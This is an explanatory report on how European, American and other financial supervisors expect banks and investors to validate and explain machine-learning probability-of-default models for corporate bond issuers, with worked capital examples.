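The EBA received only 14 replies, eight of them from associations. Its follow-up report, *Machine Learning for IRB Models* (2023), advises caution about drawing conclusions from such early experience. Most respondents who used or planned to use machine learning chose it for probability of default (PD) models, mainly for the ranking step. Some used it only to build challenger models or to choose inputs for a conventional regression.

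Shapley values were the most common way of explaining the models, at 40%, followed by better documentation (28%), charts (20%) and sensitivity analysis (8%). The EBA calls these shares of respondents, but they are more likely shares of all the tools respondents mentioned, because 40% of 14 respondents is not a whole number. The number of banks that relied on Shapley values is therefore unclear.

One respondent warned that machine learning is harder to use where defaults are rare, because training, validation and testing all need data. Bond issuers rarely default, so the warning applies to them. But banks have tried machine learning for large companies. *Response to discussion on machine learning for IRB models*, which summarises several firms' practices, mentions a machine-learning component inside an approved IRB rating system for corporate borrowers and a model that assesses the text of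 large companies' annual reports as one part of their rating. Both use machine learning for only part of the rating, which is easier to defend than using it for the whole rating.

Another *Response to discussion on machine learning for IRB models* describes other banks that were developing or finalising such models but waiting for guidance or the first approvals before they risked an application.

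The EBA kept its recommendations after the consultation. It advised banks to avoid complexity that does not significantly improve prediction, to analyse how each input affects the output, and to write a plain summary of the main inputs for everyone who uses the model. It did not list acceptable algorithms. It expected credit models to need updating only rarely, since credit risk changes more slowly than market risk.

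In one recommendation, the EBA warned that machine learning can make ratings react too quickly to current conditions and so change required capital rapidly. Models that use share prices are prone to this. If a fall in the share price moves the issuer in the example from a grade with a PD of 1% to one with 2%, the requirement rises from €6.6 million to €8.2 million, perhaps within weeks. When this happens to many issuers at once, the bank needs more capital just as capital becomes hard to raise. A logistic regression on the same inputs would have the same problem, so the cause is mostly the choice of data.

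### Intesa Sanpaolo's approved model

Intesa Sanpaolo, one of Italy's largest banks, gave the most detailed public account of machine learning in a capital model. In its reply to the consultation, *EBA Discussion Paper on Machine Learning for IRB Models* (2022), it reported that its supervisor had in 2021 validated machine-learning components in its model for small businesses. The bank was awaiting a decision on a similar model for retail customers.

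The bank used XGBoost to rank borrowers and proceeded cautiously:

1. It started from the same list of candidate inputs that it would have used for a traditional model.
2. It fitted both XGBoost and a logistic regression, using 80% of the data for training and 20% for testing.
3. It chose XGBoost's settings by cross-validation, which means training on most of the training data, testing on the part left out, and repeating this until every part has been left out once.
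4. It removed the less important inputs as long as performance hardly changed.
5. It explained the result with SHAP, which worked best of the methods it tried.

Staff review the model once a year with new data and decide whether to keep, recalibrate or re-estimate it. The model does not retrain itself. Intesa Sanpaolo believes that managers can learn much the same about the inputs from SHAP as they would from a regression. The reply calls the gain in performance "quite satisfactory" but gives no figures, so outsiders can't judge whether the extra complexity was worthwhile.

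The case shows that a supervisor will accept gradient boosting explained with SHAP, at least as part of a rating model. It is weaker evidence that one would do so for bond issuers. Intesa Sanpaolo chose these two groups because it had enough borrowers in them, and because their ratings are largely automatic and analysts seldom overrule them. Large companies are the opposite, with few defaults and analysts who know each borrower.

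### What the European Central Bank expects

The ECB decides whether the largest banks in the euro area may use an internal model. In July 2025 it added a section on machine learning to its guide to internal models, and it kept the section when it updated the guide in June 2026. The ECB (2026) describes the guide as its understanding of existing law, so the guide does not create new legal requirements, but a bank that wants approval still has good reason to follow it.

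The section covers complex models that have many parameters, capture strongly nonlinear effects or need large amounts of data. It excludes linear and logistic regression but clearly covers boosted ensembles. The ECB would generally treat a switch from a regression to an ensemble as a material change that needs its approval.

A bank might, for example, apply to use a model like Raab's, which uses XGBoost to predict defaults by American bond issuers from four accounting and four stock-market inputs.

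#### Showing that the complexity is worthwhile

The ECB expects banks to avoid unnecessary complexity and to weigh any added complexity against better performance, more efficient decisions and better risk management. It sets no minimum gain. Raab's XGBoost had an AUC 0.022 higher than a logistic regression's in the later test years. That is a real improvement, but the regression used no transformed inputs. A supervisor could reasonably ask whether a better regression, or an explainable boosting machine, would close most of the gap. Until the bank runs that comparison, the model probably doesn't meet the ECB's expectation on complexity.

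The short list of inputs helps because the ECB wants more justification as a bank adds inputs, and it expects experts from the business side to confirm that each one makes economic sense. Eight familiar measures are easier to discuss with them than 64 overlapping ratios.

#### Explaining the model to different people

When the link between a model's inputs and output is not straightforward, the ECB expects tools that show how much each input contributes overall, how the output changes as that input changes, and what the key inputs contribute to each individual forecast. SHAP and accumulated local effects plots can supply all three. The explanations must also be "robust, accurate and actionable", where actionable means that the reader can act on them, for example by overruling a rating.

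The ECB leaves it to the bank to decide how much each group needs to know. For the bond model, a sensible division might be:

| Reader | Task | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Validator | Challenge the design | Curve for every input, and its importance across many retrained models |
| Credit analyst | Accept or overrule one rating | Main contributions to that issuer's score |
| Senior manager | Approve the model | Short summary of the main inputs, their effects and the known weaknesses |
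| Internal auditor | Check that staff followed the rules | Records of versions, settings and decisions |

The model can satisfy the validator and the senior manager, because overall patterns tend to be fairly stable. The analyst is harder to satisfy, because each input's contribution to a single forecast depends on the reference companies and on how the software treats related inputs. The small number of defaults makes these contributions even less certain. The bank could group overlapping inputs and show the analyst only contributions that keep the same sign across retrained models. Whether the result is accurate enough would still be a matter of judgement, since the ECB gives no test for it.

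#### Checking the explanation tool every year

The ECB wants validators to review the explanation tools as well as the model at least once a year, and to check whether the tools still suit the model. The bank must document the tools' weaknesses, particularly when a tool is itself a model, as LIME is. SHAP also depends on modelling choices.

For the bond model, a useful yearly review would recalculate a sample of explanations with different random seeds and a newer set of reference companies. If an issuer's leverage changes from a reason for a high PD to a reason for a low one, the validators need to find out whether the model has changed or only the reference companies. A bank that installed a SHAP program once and has used the default settings ever since would fail on this point.

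#### Reproducing the result exactly

Replicability is the easiest requirement for the boosted model to meet. The bank has to record the model's parameters, settings and random seeds. The ECB says the bank may also have to store the order of the companies in the training data. A program that samples companies at random usually picks them by row number, so if someone re-sorts the file, the same seed selects different companies and produces a slightly different ensemble.

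#### Measuring default rates on companies the model has not seen

In the second step, the bank turns the ranking into PDs by measuring each grade's default rate, often on the same companies it used to train the ranking. The ECB warns that this reuse can bias the PDs of a machine-learning model, making them too low in the safest grades and too high in the riskiest.

An ensemble partly memorises its training data, so it places past defaulters in the worst grades more reliably than it will place future ones. This makes the best grades appear safer than they are. Suppose the safest grade has a default rate of 0.1% among the training companies but 0.4% among new ones. On €100 million of bonds, the capital formula gives €2.1 million at the first rate and €4.5 million at the second. The bank would hold less than half the capital it needs, and it might not notice for years because defaults in that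 grade are so rare.

The boosted bond model fails if the bank follows the usual practice of measuring default rates using scores from a model trained on the same issuers. A simple remedy is to split the issuers into five groups and score each group with an ensemble trained on the other four. The bank can then measure default rates using scores that don't depend on whether the company being scored defaulted.

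#### Keeping updates under control

If a model adjusts itself as new data arrive, the ECB expects the bank to justify the model, monitor it, and prevent it from making any material change automatically. A significant change in how the model ranks borrowers counts as material, and the bank may not split a large change into small ones to avoid asking for approval. A bond model that retrains itself every month would have great difficulty meeting these requirements, but one that stays fixed between yearly reviews, like Intesa Sanpaolo's, should meet them.

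#### Limiting how often people overrule the model

An analyst who overrules a machine-learning rating needs to thoroughly understand what produced it. The ECB expects the bank to consult its explanation tools before each override and advises it to record which tools it considered. The bank should also document the information the analyst had that was not in the model.

The explanation can prevent double counting. Suppose an analyst wants to lower an issuer's PD because a much stronger company has agreed to buy it. The issuer's share price recently jumped because of the takeover, and the SHAP values show that this jump has already lowered the PD considerably. The PD therefore already reflects part of the good news, and the analyst should make a smaller adjustment or none.

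The ECB treats frequent or poorly justified overrides by analysts as a strong sign of problems with a model's design, especially its complexity, but it doesn't specify how many overrides are too many. This is a serious obstacle for models of large bond issuers, because analysts follow each company closely and often know things that eight inputs don't capture. Discouraging overrides would sacrifice the human judgement that the law requires. A better solution is to give the analyst's assessment a defined place in the rating, for example as a separate score for management quality, and keep overrides for exceptional cases.

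#### Making sense in a stress test

Banks that use the model in their own assessment of how much capital they need must also show that its stress test results are explainable, plausible and not too optimistic. A boosted model may fail this requirement because its PDs stop rising once share prices fall further than they ever did in the training data. The bank would then have to add a margin or use another model for the stress test. The PDs from a logistic regression keep rising, although nobody knows whether by the right amount.

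### What the industry objects to

Intesa Sanpaolo argued that the general rules for IRB models were already extensive enough, and that special tests for machine learning would raise costs without adding anything. It wanted approval to be neutral between technologies and to properly recognise better performance. The German Banking Industry Committee (GBIC) also objected, arguing that machine-learning algorithms and their data are not inherently more complex than traditional methods, and that the particular application is what counts.

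Other responses asked for more guidance. A third *Response to discussion on machine learning for IRB models* asked for a clear supervisory scheme that applies the same rules to the same activity and risk. These requests are hard to reconcile with Intesa Sanpaolo's, because guidance precise enough to reassure a hesitant bank will look like a special rule to a bank that already has approval.

Supervisors mostly sided with those who wanted clarity. The ECB said it added the machine-learning section because the industry had asked for clarification. It also partly accommodated the critics by scaling its expectations to a model's complexity and to the role machine learning plays in it. A bank that uses an ensemble only to choose inputs for a regression faces much lighter demands than one that uses it for the whole ranking.

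GBIC's objection is still partly valid. The ECB describes machine-learning techniques as highly complex and hard to explain, which is true of a large ensemble but not of every method with many parameters. An explainable boosting machine, for instance, is strongly nonlinear but still readable. The guide does not make clear whether such a model should be classed with logistic regression or with XGBoost. If supervisors treat it like XGBoost, banks lose one of the main reasons to choose it.

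Intesa Sanpaolo wants better performance to count in a model's favour. The supervisors' strongest argument against this is that a bank gains from a low PD estimate immediately, but it may take years for defaults to show that the estimate was wrong. Until then, the supervisor's main protection is the extra testing done at the start. The same argument applies to regressions, though an ensemble gives a bank more settings to try until it gets an attractive capital figure.

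### How other countries differ

The Basel standards are minimums that each country writes into its own law, so the basic requirements for documentation, human judgement and actual use of the model are similar wherever supervisors allow the IRB approach. Countries differ mainly in how much a bank's own PD affects its capital and where the guidance on machine learning appears.

British IRB rules grew out of EU law and still resemble it. The Prudential Regulation Authority deals with machine learning mainly through general principles for managing model risk, which apply to all of a bank's models, including those that set capital. A British bank using the boosted bond model would therefore face many of the same questions, but would have no machine-learning chapter specifically for capital models to follow.

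In the United States, the largest banks must meet capital requirements based on standard formulas and on their own models. If the standard formulas produce the higher requirement, a better PD model does not reduce the capital a bank must hold. In 2023, US regulators proposed to stop using banks' own models for credit-risk capital. Under such a system, a bank could still use an ensemble to choose bonds and set limits, but the ensemble's explanations would have to satisfy the general guidance on model risk instead of IRB rules.

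## What general guidance on model risk requires

US supervisors replaced their general guidance on model risk on 17 April 2026. The new version covers models that banks use for lending, trading and investing, including those not used to set capital, so it applies to an ensemble that helps a bank choose corporate bonds. Supervisors in Britain, Canada, India and Singapore have written or proposed similar guidance. Most of them want a bank to be able to explain its important models to the people who validate, approve and use them, but they tend to accept other checks where a full explanation is not possible. None of this guidance gives a bond issuer the right to know why its estimated probability of default is high.

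### The American guidance of April 2026

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, replaces the 2011 guidance, SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve issued the new guidance jointly with the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The agencies expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though it may also be relevant to a smaller bank that relies on many complex models.

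The agencies want banks to check a model more closely when more depends on it. Suppose a bank uses one XGBoost default model in two places. Its research desk uses the PDs to decide which issuers to read about first, and its treasury uses them to set limits on a $15 billion bond portfolio. The model's inherent risk, which comes from its complexity, assumptions and data, is the same in both. But the treasury's use involves far more money, and the agencies generally consider models used to manage financial risk to be riskier than others. The bank might decide that the research desk's use is immaterial and only monitor it, whereas the treasury's use calls for rigorous validation.

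Banks should also consider how their models depend on one another. If the same PDs go into loan prices, bond limits and the stress test, an error in the leverage data will distort all three.

The 2011 and 2026 texts differ on several points that affect default models:

| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a model | A quantitative method that uses statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories, techniques and assumptions to produce estimates | Only a "complex" method based on statistical, economic or financial theories |
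| Size of bank | No threshold from the Federal Reserve or the OCC | Mainly banks above $30 billion |
| Soundness of the design | Theory and logic documented and generally backed by published research and industry practice | Theory for some models, interpretability measures or benchmarking for others |
| Regular review | At least once a year for each model | Depends on the model, its use and how often it changes |
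| AI | Not mentioned | Generative and agentic AI excluded, other AI included |
| Force | Describes what banks "should" do | Non-compliance brings no supervisory criticism |

The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell describes the change as a shift towards a more flexible approach based on principles. The wording supports this description, since "should" appears throughout the 2011 guidance but only once in the new guidance, in a footnote about generative and agentic AI. Elsewhere the agencies describe what "sound practice" involves or what banks "generally" do.

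It is unclear whether the narrower definition covers some default models. The definition excludes simple arithmetic of the kind found in spreadsheets, and rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. A bank could argue either way about Altman's Z-score, because adding its five terms is simple arithmetic but Altman chose their weights with a statistical technique. A boosted ensemble is clearly included, because the agencies say their principles apply to AI that is neither generative nor agentic.

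### Explanation as one way to show that a model is sound

To check a model's conceptual soundness, a validator asks whether its design makes sense, regardless of how well it has predicted so far. For a Merton model, this mostly means examining the theory's assumptions. For example, the validator can ask whether the company has a single debt due on one date, and how the probability of default changes if it doesn't. An XGBoost model has no such theory to examine, because the software chose its splits from the data.

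In a single sentence on this issue, the agencies write that evaluating theory may be important for some models, but "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" may be more practical for others. This helps banks that want to use ensembles, because under the 2011 text a validator could reasonably object that no published research supported the particular pattern in a model of five hundred trees.

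The guidance uses the word "or", so a bank has a choice. It could use SHAP values and accumulated local effects plots to show that its model treats leverage and cash sensibly. It could instead compare the ensemble's PDs with those from a logistic regression and a Merton model, without explaining any forecasts. The European Central Bank, by contrast, expects banks to use explanation tools whenever the workings of a complex capital model are not straightforward.

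Benchmarking is a weak substitute if the models learned from the same history. Suppose a bank trains an ensemble and a regression on the same ten years of easy credit. Both give short-term debt no weight, and their PDs differ by less than half a percentage point for 95% of issuers. Both models have the same fault, so their close match is poor evidence of a sound design. A chart of the ensemble's PD against short-term debt would show the fault. A Merton model might also expose it if the analyst gives short-term debt extra weight when setting the default point, as commercial versions usually do.

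The agencies don't say how good an interpretability measure or how close a benchmark has to be. They want validators to examine both the quality and the amount of the evidence. They also want "effective challenge", meaning criticism from experts who are independent of the model's developers and have enough standing in the bank to get the model changed, so a validator with those powers could insist on seeing the chart.

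Under the guidance, a bank may also use a model before validating it if the need is urgent, for example when share prices collapse and the old model's PDs no longer make sense. The bank should then tell users about the model's limitations and consider restricting its use. A bank that buys PDs from a vendor may never see the code or data behind them, but the agencies still consider it sound practice to understand the product's design, development data and performance. They leave the bank and the vendor to work out how to do this when the design is secret.

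### What happens to a bank that ignores it

The agencies state that SR 26-2 sets no enforceable standards and that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism". Banks had treated the 2011 guidance almost as a rule, because examiners could criticise them for departing from it. Now SR 26-2 alone gives examiners no grounds to criticise a bank that cannot explain its ensemble model.

Under a footnote, supervisors keep part of their old power and can still act against violations of law, or against unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk. Suppose the bank with the $15 billion portfolio never validates its default model, raises its limits for speculative-grade issuers because the PDs look low, and then loses $900 million when many of them default. An examiner could call this an unsafe practice without relying on the guidance. But that case is much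 easier to make after the loss, and validation is meant to find a model's faults before a loss occurs.

The agencies also withdrew some older guidance that dealt directly with explainability. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the change to national banks, withdrew the OCC's 2021 booklet for examiners on the subject and its 1997 guidance on credit-scoring models. The booklet had said that the appropriate level of explainability depends on how a bank uses the model and how risky that use is. SR 26-2 mentions interpretability once and does not define it.

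Large banks will probably keep explaining their important models anyway. They have built validation teams and written internal policies around the 2011 guidance, and banks with European or British subsidiaries still have to satisfy supervisors there. The new wording matters most to a bank just above or below $30 billion that has to decide how much validation to pay for.

### Language models and agents

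SR 26-2 excludes generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence. The agencies excluded them because both are new and changing quickly. Law360's *OCC Says AI Presents A Double-Edged Sword To Banks* reports that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told a meeting in May that other risk-management and governance practices would have to support the use of these systems.

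The principles cover only part of some default models. A language model might read each issuer's annual report and give it a stress score from 0 to 10, which XGBoost then uses as one of eight inputs. The principles cover XGBoost but not the language model. A sensible validator would test the score as carefully as any other input, for instance by scoring the same report twenty times and checking how much the score varies.

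On 4 November 2026, the OCC filled part of the gap with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners named after the US government's new term for AI. The framework covers uses including credit decisions, risk management and market activities. The OCC notes that it applies more to generative and agentic systems, since SR 26-2 already covers the others.

The OCC's main principle is that controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of a failure grow, while the system's technical sophistication matters less. In its example, a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff write drafts. For bonds, a program that automatically sells any holding whose probability of default exceeds 5% could quickly do more damage than a language model that drafts credit memos for an analyst to correct. A mistaken sale of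 a thinly traded bond is also hard to reverse.

Explainability is one of many factors in deciding how risky a use of AI is. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists it alongside reversibility, financial impact, autonomy and the sensitivity of the data. The law firm also reports the OCC's concern that complex and opaque systems may make it harder to explain an outcome or to notice that the bank is breaking a rule. An agent that trades bonds for reasons nobody can reconstruct would therefore tend to fall into a higher risk class, with closer human supervision and more independent testing.

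The OCC's framework for examining banks' use of super intelligence binds banks even less than SR 26-2 does. According to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves with it, and examiners are not to treat AI as a separate category of risk. The framework still gives banks a good idea of what examiners may ask. It applies only to OCC examinations, so it does not cover state-chartered banks supervised by the Federal Reserve.

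More guidance may follow. The three agencies announced in April that they would soon ask the public for information on model risk and banks' use of AI. Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026) quotes the OCC's spring report, which listed "lack of explainability" first among the challenges that advanced AI creates.

### How other supervisors treat explanation

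Few financial supervisors have written binding rules for AI. *Regulating AI in the financial sector* (Crisanto, Leuterio and colleagues, 2024) suggests this is because existing rules on governance, risk management and consumer protection already cover the same themes. It recommends that supervisors with guidance on model risk add their expectations for explainability, including how a firm should choose an explanation method and judge whether it works.

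The guidance outside the United States comes closer to this recommendation. The table compares the main texts, with India's as it stood in its June 2026 draft and Singapore's as proposed in November 2025:

| | Is explanation required? | For whom? | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | One option among several | Validators | No criticism for non-compliance alone |
| United Kingdom | Indirectly, through the model's risk rating | Validators and senior managers | Supervisory expectation |
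| Canada | In proportion to risk | Those who approve, validate and use the model | Supervisory expectation from May 2027 |
| India | To a level the lender sets, with extra controls if it falls short | Not specified | Principles, worded as "should" |
| Singapore | In proportion to risk | Staff, and customers where relevant | Proposed guidelines |
| International insurance supervisors | In proportion to risk | Supervisors, boards and customers | Advice to national supervisors |

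#### Britain

The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), known as SS1/23, took effect in May 2024. It applies to banks that have permission to use internal models to calculate capital requirements, and covers all their models, including those that only help to pick bonds. The authority defines a model more broadly than the American agencies now do. The output can be qualitative, so a system that labels issuers "stable" or "deteriorating" can count as a model without producing a PD.

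A British bank rates each model by its importance and its complexity. For newer techniques, the authority lets the bank consider interpretability and explainability when it rates complexity. An opaque ensemble can therefore get a higher complexity rating than a scorecard used for the same purpose, and the bank then has to validate it more thoroughly. The bank can still use the ensemble if it judges that the extra accuracy justifies the cost of the extra validation.

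These principles are expectations, not rules, but they have more force than SR 26-2. The bank has to assess itself against them and plan how to fix any shortfall. It also has to make a named senior manager responsible for its framework, so a supervisor who is dissatisfied with the treasury's default model knows whom to contact.

#### Canada

Canada's bank and insurance supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), published the final version of Guideline E-23 in September 2025, and it takes effect on 1 May 2027. An earlier version covered only deposit-taking institutions, but the new one also applies to insurers, and its definition of a model explicitly includes AI and machine learning.

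Each institution gives its models a risk rating and scales its controls to that rating. OSFI expects institutions to consider explainability when they develop and review models, but sets no test that an explanation must pass. The guideline covers insurers as well as banks, so a Canadian life insurer that uses an ensemble to choose 20-year corporate bonds will have to justify the model to the same supervisor as a bank that uses one to price company loans.

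#### India

The Reserve Bank of India (RBI) has given the fullest guidance on what a lender should do when it cannot explain a model. When the RBI (2026) opened its consultation in June, it said that an earlier draft from 2024 had covered only models used in credit. The new draft, *Guidance on Regulatory Principles for Model Risk Management, 2026* (2026), covers all models at banks, finance companies and several other kinds of institution.

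The RBI defines explainability as the ability to express the important factors behind a model's results in an understandable way. It says each lender should set its own threshold for how explainable its AI models must be, with a higher threshold for models that drive material decisions or significantly affect customers or the lender's operations. The lender in the earlier example might require only a global chart of the main inputs when its research desk uses the model, but stable reasons for each issuer's PD when its treasury uses the model to set limits.

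If a model can't be fully explained, the lender should add controls such as more testing, more frequent validation, restrictions on use, and corroboration of the output before relying on it. A treasury might accept the ensemble's PD automatically when it is within one rating grade of a scorecard's, and send every other issuer to an analyst. If the two differ by more than one grade on 8% of 1,500 issuers, the analysts have 120 cases to review.

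This resembles the waiver that Pérez-Cruz and colleagues proposed, except that theirs depends on clearly better performance. The Indian draft would have lenders weigh a model's costs and benefits before adopting it, but does not make better performance a condition for allowing a black box. A lender could in principle keep an opaque model that is no more accurate than a scorecard, as long as it applied the extra controls.

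The draft is stricter than the American guidance in other ways:

- A spreadsheet that sets loan prices counts as a model, however simple its arithmetic.
- A simple design must not disguise the importance of a model. A logistic regression that sets limits for the whole portfolio would still belong in a high tier.
- The risk committee of the board has to approve every high-risk model.
- If a vendor does not disclose enough about its AI model, the lender should identify the resulting risks and reduce them, for example by limiting the model's use.

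The RBI issued the final guidance on 3 December 2026. EconoTimes' *RBI Issues Model-Risk Guidance Covering AI and Third-Party Systems* (2026) confirms that it kept the draft's requirements for board committee approval of high-risk models, independent validation and human oversight. The article does not mention explainability, so the final wording on unexplained models may differ from the draft. The guidance does not cover many of India's bond investors, because other regulators supervise insurers and mutual funds.

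#### Singapore

The Monetary Authority of Singapore began in 2018 with voluntary principles for fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency. Their provisions on explanation were mainly for individuals who want to know how a firm used their data, so they offered little to a company whose bonds a bank had declined to buy.

In November 2025 the authority proposed guidelines on AI risk for all financial institutions, including banks, insurers and fund managers. A firm would assess each use of AI by its impact, its complexity and how far the firm relies on it, and then apply controls in proportion, including on explainability. It is useful to measure reliance separately because an opaque default model used to check an analyst's rating needs less explanation than the same model would if nobody else assessed the issuer. Such guidelines are not law in Singapore, but the authority can consider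 a firm's failure to follow them when it judges how well the firm manages risk.

#### Insurance supervisors

Insurers are among the largest holders of corporate bonds. Life insurers buy long-dated bonds to match the pensions and other benefits they have promised to pay decades from now.

An insurer's own default model usually does not determine the capital it must hold against a bond. Under the EU's standard formula, for example, the requirement depends on the bond's rating and its duration, a measure of how strongly its price responds to changes in yield. For €100 million of bonds with a duration of five years, the assumed loss is €12.5 million if the rating is BBB and €22.5 million if it is BB, before any allowance for diversification. An insurer that uses a model to predict a downgrade and sells in time could therefore avoid a large increase in required capital. The insurer would need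 its supervisor's approval to use such a model to calculate capital, but not to use it for investing, so general guidance is the main check on the quality of a model used for investing.

In its July 2025 *Application Paper on the supervision of artificial intelligence*, the International Association of Insurance Supervisors expects insurers to be able to explain what their AI systems do, at a level that suits the audience and the risk. A supervisor might want evidence about the whole model, while a board member might need only a page on its main inputs and weaknesses. Where a system is hard to explain, the paper suggests other safeguards, such as closer human oversight.

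An application paper advises national supervisors on how to apply the association's existing principles. It sets no new standards, and each country decides what to do with the advice. Much of the paper concerns pricing and claims, where an insurer may treat customers unfairly. Policyholders never see the PD of a bond issuer and would mainly notice a bad bond model if the insurer got into trouble. For investments, the explanations that matter most are therefore those for the board and the supervisor.

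### Why consumer rules mostly miss bond issuers

Articles about explainable credit models often cite the EU's AI Act, European data protection law and the American rules on refusing credit. Lawmakers wrote these mainly to protect individuals, but most bond issuers are companies.

The AI Act classifies some uses of AI as high-risk and attaches duties to them, including documentation, human oversight and enough transparency for users to interpret the output. A person affected by a decision may also have a right to an explanation of the system's role in it. Crisanto and colleagues describe credit underwriting as high-risk under the Act, but the legal category covers only systems that evaluate the creditworthiness of natural persons or establish their credit scores, which leaves out systems that assess companies.

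A bank's default model for companies is therefore outside this category. It could fall inside if, for example, the bank also uses the system for sole traders, or to score the owner of a small company who has personally guaranteed its loan. Neither case applies to a listed company that sells €500 million of bonds. The Act's preamble also says that systems used under EU law to calculate the capital of banks and insurers should not be considered high-risk.

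The high-risk duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the duties for credit scoring and similar uses until 2 December 2027 at the latest. The timetable affects consumer lenders but not models that assess only companies.

European data protection law has the same limit, since it does not protect data about companies as such. It gives individuals rights over automated decisions that significantly affect them, including a right to meaningful information about the logic involved.

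American law reaches further. The Fair Credit Reporting Act, which requires lenders to tell people when a credit report counted against them, concerns reports on consumers. But the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a law against discrimination in lending, also covers business borrowers. Under its main regulation, known as Regulation B, what a lender must do after refusing credit depends on the size of the business:

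- If the business had revenue of $1 million or less in the previous year, the lender must give it reasons, or tell it that it has a right to ask for them, much as it would a consumer.
- If revenue was higher, the lender must tell the business of the refusal within a reasonable time. It has to give written reasons only if the business asks for them in writing within 60 days.

Suppose a manufacturer with revenue of $800 million applies to an American bank for a $50 million loan, and the bank refuses because its ensemble estimates the PD at 6%. If the manufacturer asks for written reasons, the bank must supply them. In consumer notices, Regulation B does not let a lender say only that the applicant's score was too low, and a bank would be unwise to give a large company a less informative answer. The bank therefore needs a way to trace the ensemble's PD to a few true reasons, such as heavy debt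 and a shortage of cash. SHAP can produce these reasons, but they are less reliable when there are few defaults in the data and the financial ratios overlap.

Suppose the manufacturer sells $50 million of bonds instead. A fund whose model also puts the PD at 6% decides not to buy. The manufacturer never applied to the fund for credit in Regulation B's sense, so the fund does not have to notify it of anything. It is even clearer that an investor who sells the bonds a year later because the PD has risen does not have to notify the manufacturer, since nobody is asking that investor for a loan. The manufacturer would see only that its bonds now yield more, and would have to ask investors why.

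## What bond investors and rating agencies need to know

A fund doesn't have to tell an issuer why it declined to buy a bond, but the fund's own managers and clients want reasons. They ask different questions from a supervisor, who mainly worries that a bank's estimated probabilities of default (PDs) are too low. An investor loses money when a PD is wrong in either direction, and even a correct PD is of little use to her if the bond's price already reflects it.

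Suppose issuer A has an annual probability of default (PD) of 4% and its bonds yield 5 percentage points more than safe ones, while issuer B has a PD of 0.5% and its bonds yield 0.2 points more. If bondholders would lose 60% in a default, the expected loss is 2.4% a year for A and 0.3% for B. A's extra yield exceeds its expected loss by 2.6 points, while B's falls short by 0.1 points, so B is the worse investment even though a supervisor would look harder at A.

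The investor also wants to know what would change the forecast, and whether the model reflects something her analyst missed. It helps to explain how the PD has changed since the analyst last looked. Here is an invented issuer whose PD rose from 2% to 5% in a quarter:

| Reason | Change in PD |
|---|---|
| The share price fell by 30% | +1.9 points |
| Cash fell relative to short-term debt | +0.8 points |
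| Leverage rose | +0.3 points |

Bond traders saw the share price fall too, so the bond's price probably reflects that already. The cash ratio is more interesting because the analyst may not have noticed in the public accounts that €300 million of old debt now counts as short-term, since it falls due within a year. She can rerun the model as if the issuer had refinanced that debt for five years to see how the forecast would change.

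### What investors say they expect

The CFA Institute report *Explainable AI in Finance* (2025) matches explanations to six groups of users. Portfolio managers and traders need a quick, visual account of what is changing their exposure. Risk teams depend on scenarios and stress tests, and regulators need records they can trace. The report draws on recent studies and industry practice, so it is better read as informed advice than as a measure of what investors want.

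It also warns that people often trust an AI system's explanations without checking them. One alternative it discusses is evaluative AI, which sets out evidence for and against competing hypotheses instead of recommending a decision. For a bond, the two hypotheses might be that the issuer can or can't refinance its debt next year. The program would list the cash, credit lines and maturing debts that support each, and the analyst would have to choose.

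Pension funds and other institutions that hire fund managers have a harder task because they judge a model they don't run. CFA Institute's *The Question That Reveals Whether a Quant Manager Can Explain a Single Trade* (2026), an opinion post, advises them to pick one trade and ask the manager why the model made it. A strong answer reconstructs the decision and connects it to economic logic. A middling answer only lists the signals that contributed, which is all a SHAP chart provides. The weakest answer cites past performance.

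If an institution asks a manager why they sold a retailer's bonds, a middling answer is that inventory added 2 points to the probability of default (PD). A strong answer adds that the stock is last season's clothing, so the retailer's banks will lend less against it just when the retailer needs cash. But a fluent manager can invent an explanation like this for almost any trade, including a bad one. The institution should therefore choose which trade the manager explains and check the explanation against the model, for example by asking what PD the model gives if inventory is normal.

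CFA Institute's *AI Hype Meets Gatekeepers* (2026) offers a broader checklist, including how long a new process ran alongside the old one, what counted as passing, and who is responsible for the decisions. For a default model, a parallel run of a few months mostly tests data handling, because few issuers default in that time. A survey of 178 investment professionals, reported in Mitra's *Asset managers face tougher AI due diligence from allocators* (2026), suggests that institutions are asking more of these questions, though the company behind the survey, Clearwater Analytics, sells technology to the industry.

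Surveys of bond investors suggest that most of them use AI for tasks other than predicting defaults. In the first quarter of 2026, the research firm Greenwich asked 57 bond traders and portfolio managers where AI has the biggest impact. Data analysis was named by 65%, document review by 47%, and automated trading by about a third. Hedgeweek's *AI boosting credit investment workflows rather than replacing traders, finds Barclays survey* describes a survey of 410 institutional credit investors. Research was their most common use of AI, and data security and privacy was the main barrier. The article also lists regulation and resistance to change as barriers, but not a lack of explanations.

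In the AFM's *AI in the Dutch asset management sector* (2026), a survey of 323 firms by the Dutch markets regulator, 170 used AI or planned to within a year. Of these, 94% used general-purpose models and only 18% had tailored models developed in-house. One reason may be that an analyst can check a language model's summary of a prospectus against the prospectus, but can't check a probability of default that way. The AFM lists limited explainability among the risks and expects managers to tell clients what role AI plays in their investments.

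Greenwich's Kevin McPartland argues that a firm cannot satisfy clients or regulators by blaming AI for a bad trade. He adds that AI, unlike ordinary software, may make different decisions from the same information. Many language models do this, but a trained tree ensemble gives the same probability of default for the same inputs until someone retrains it.

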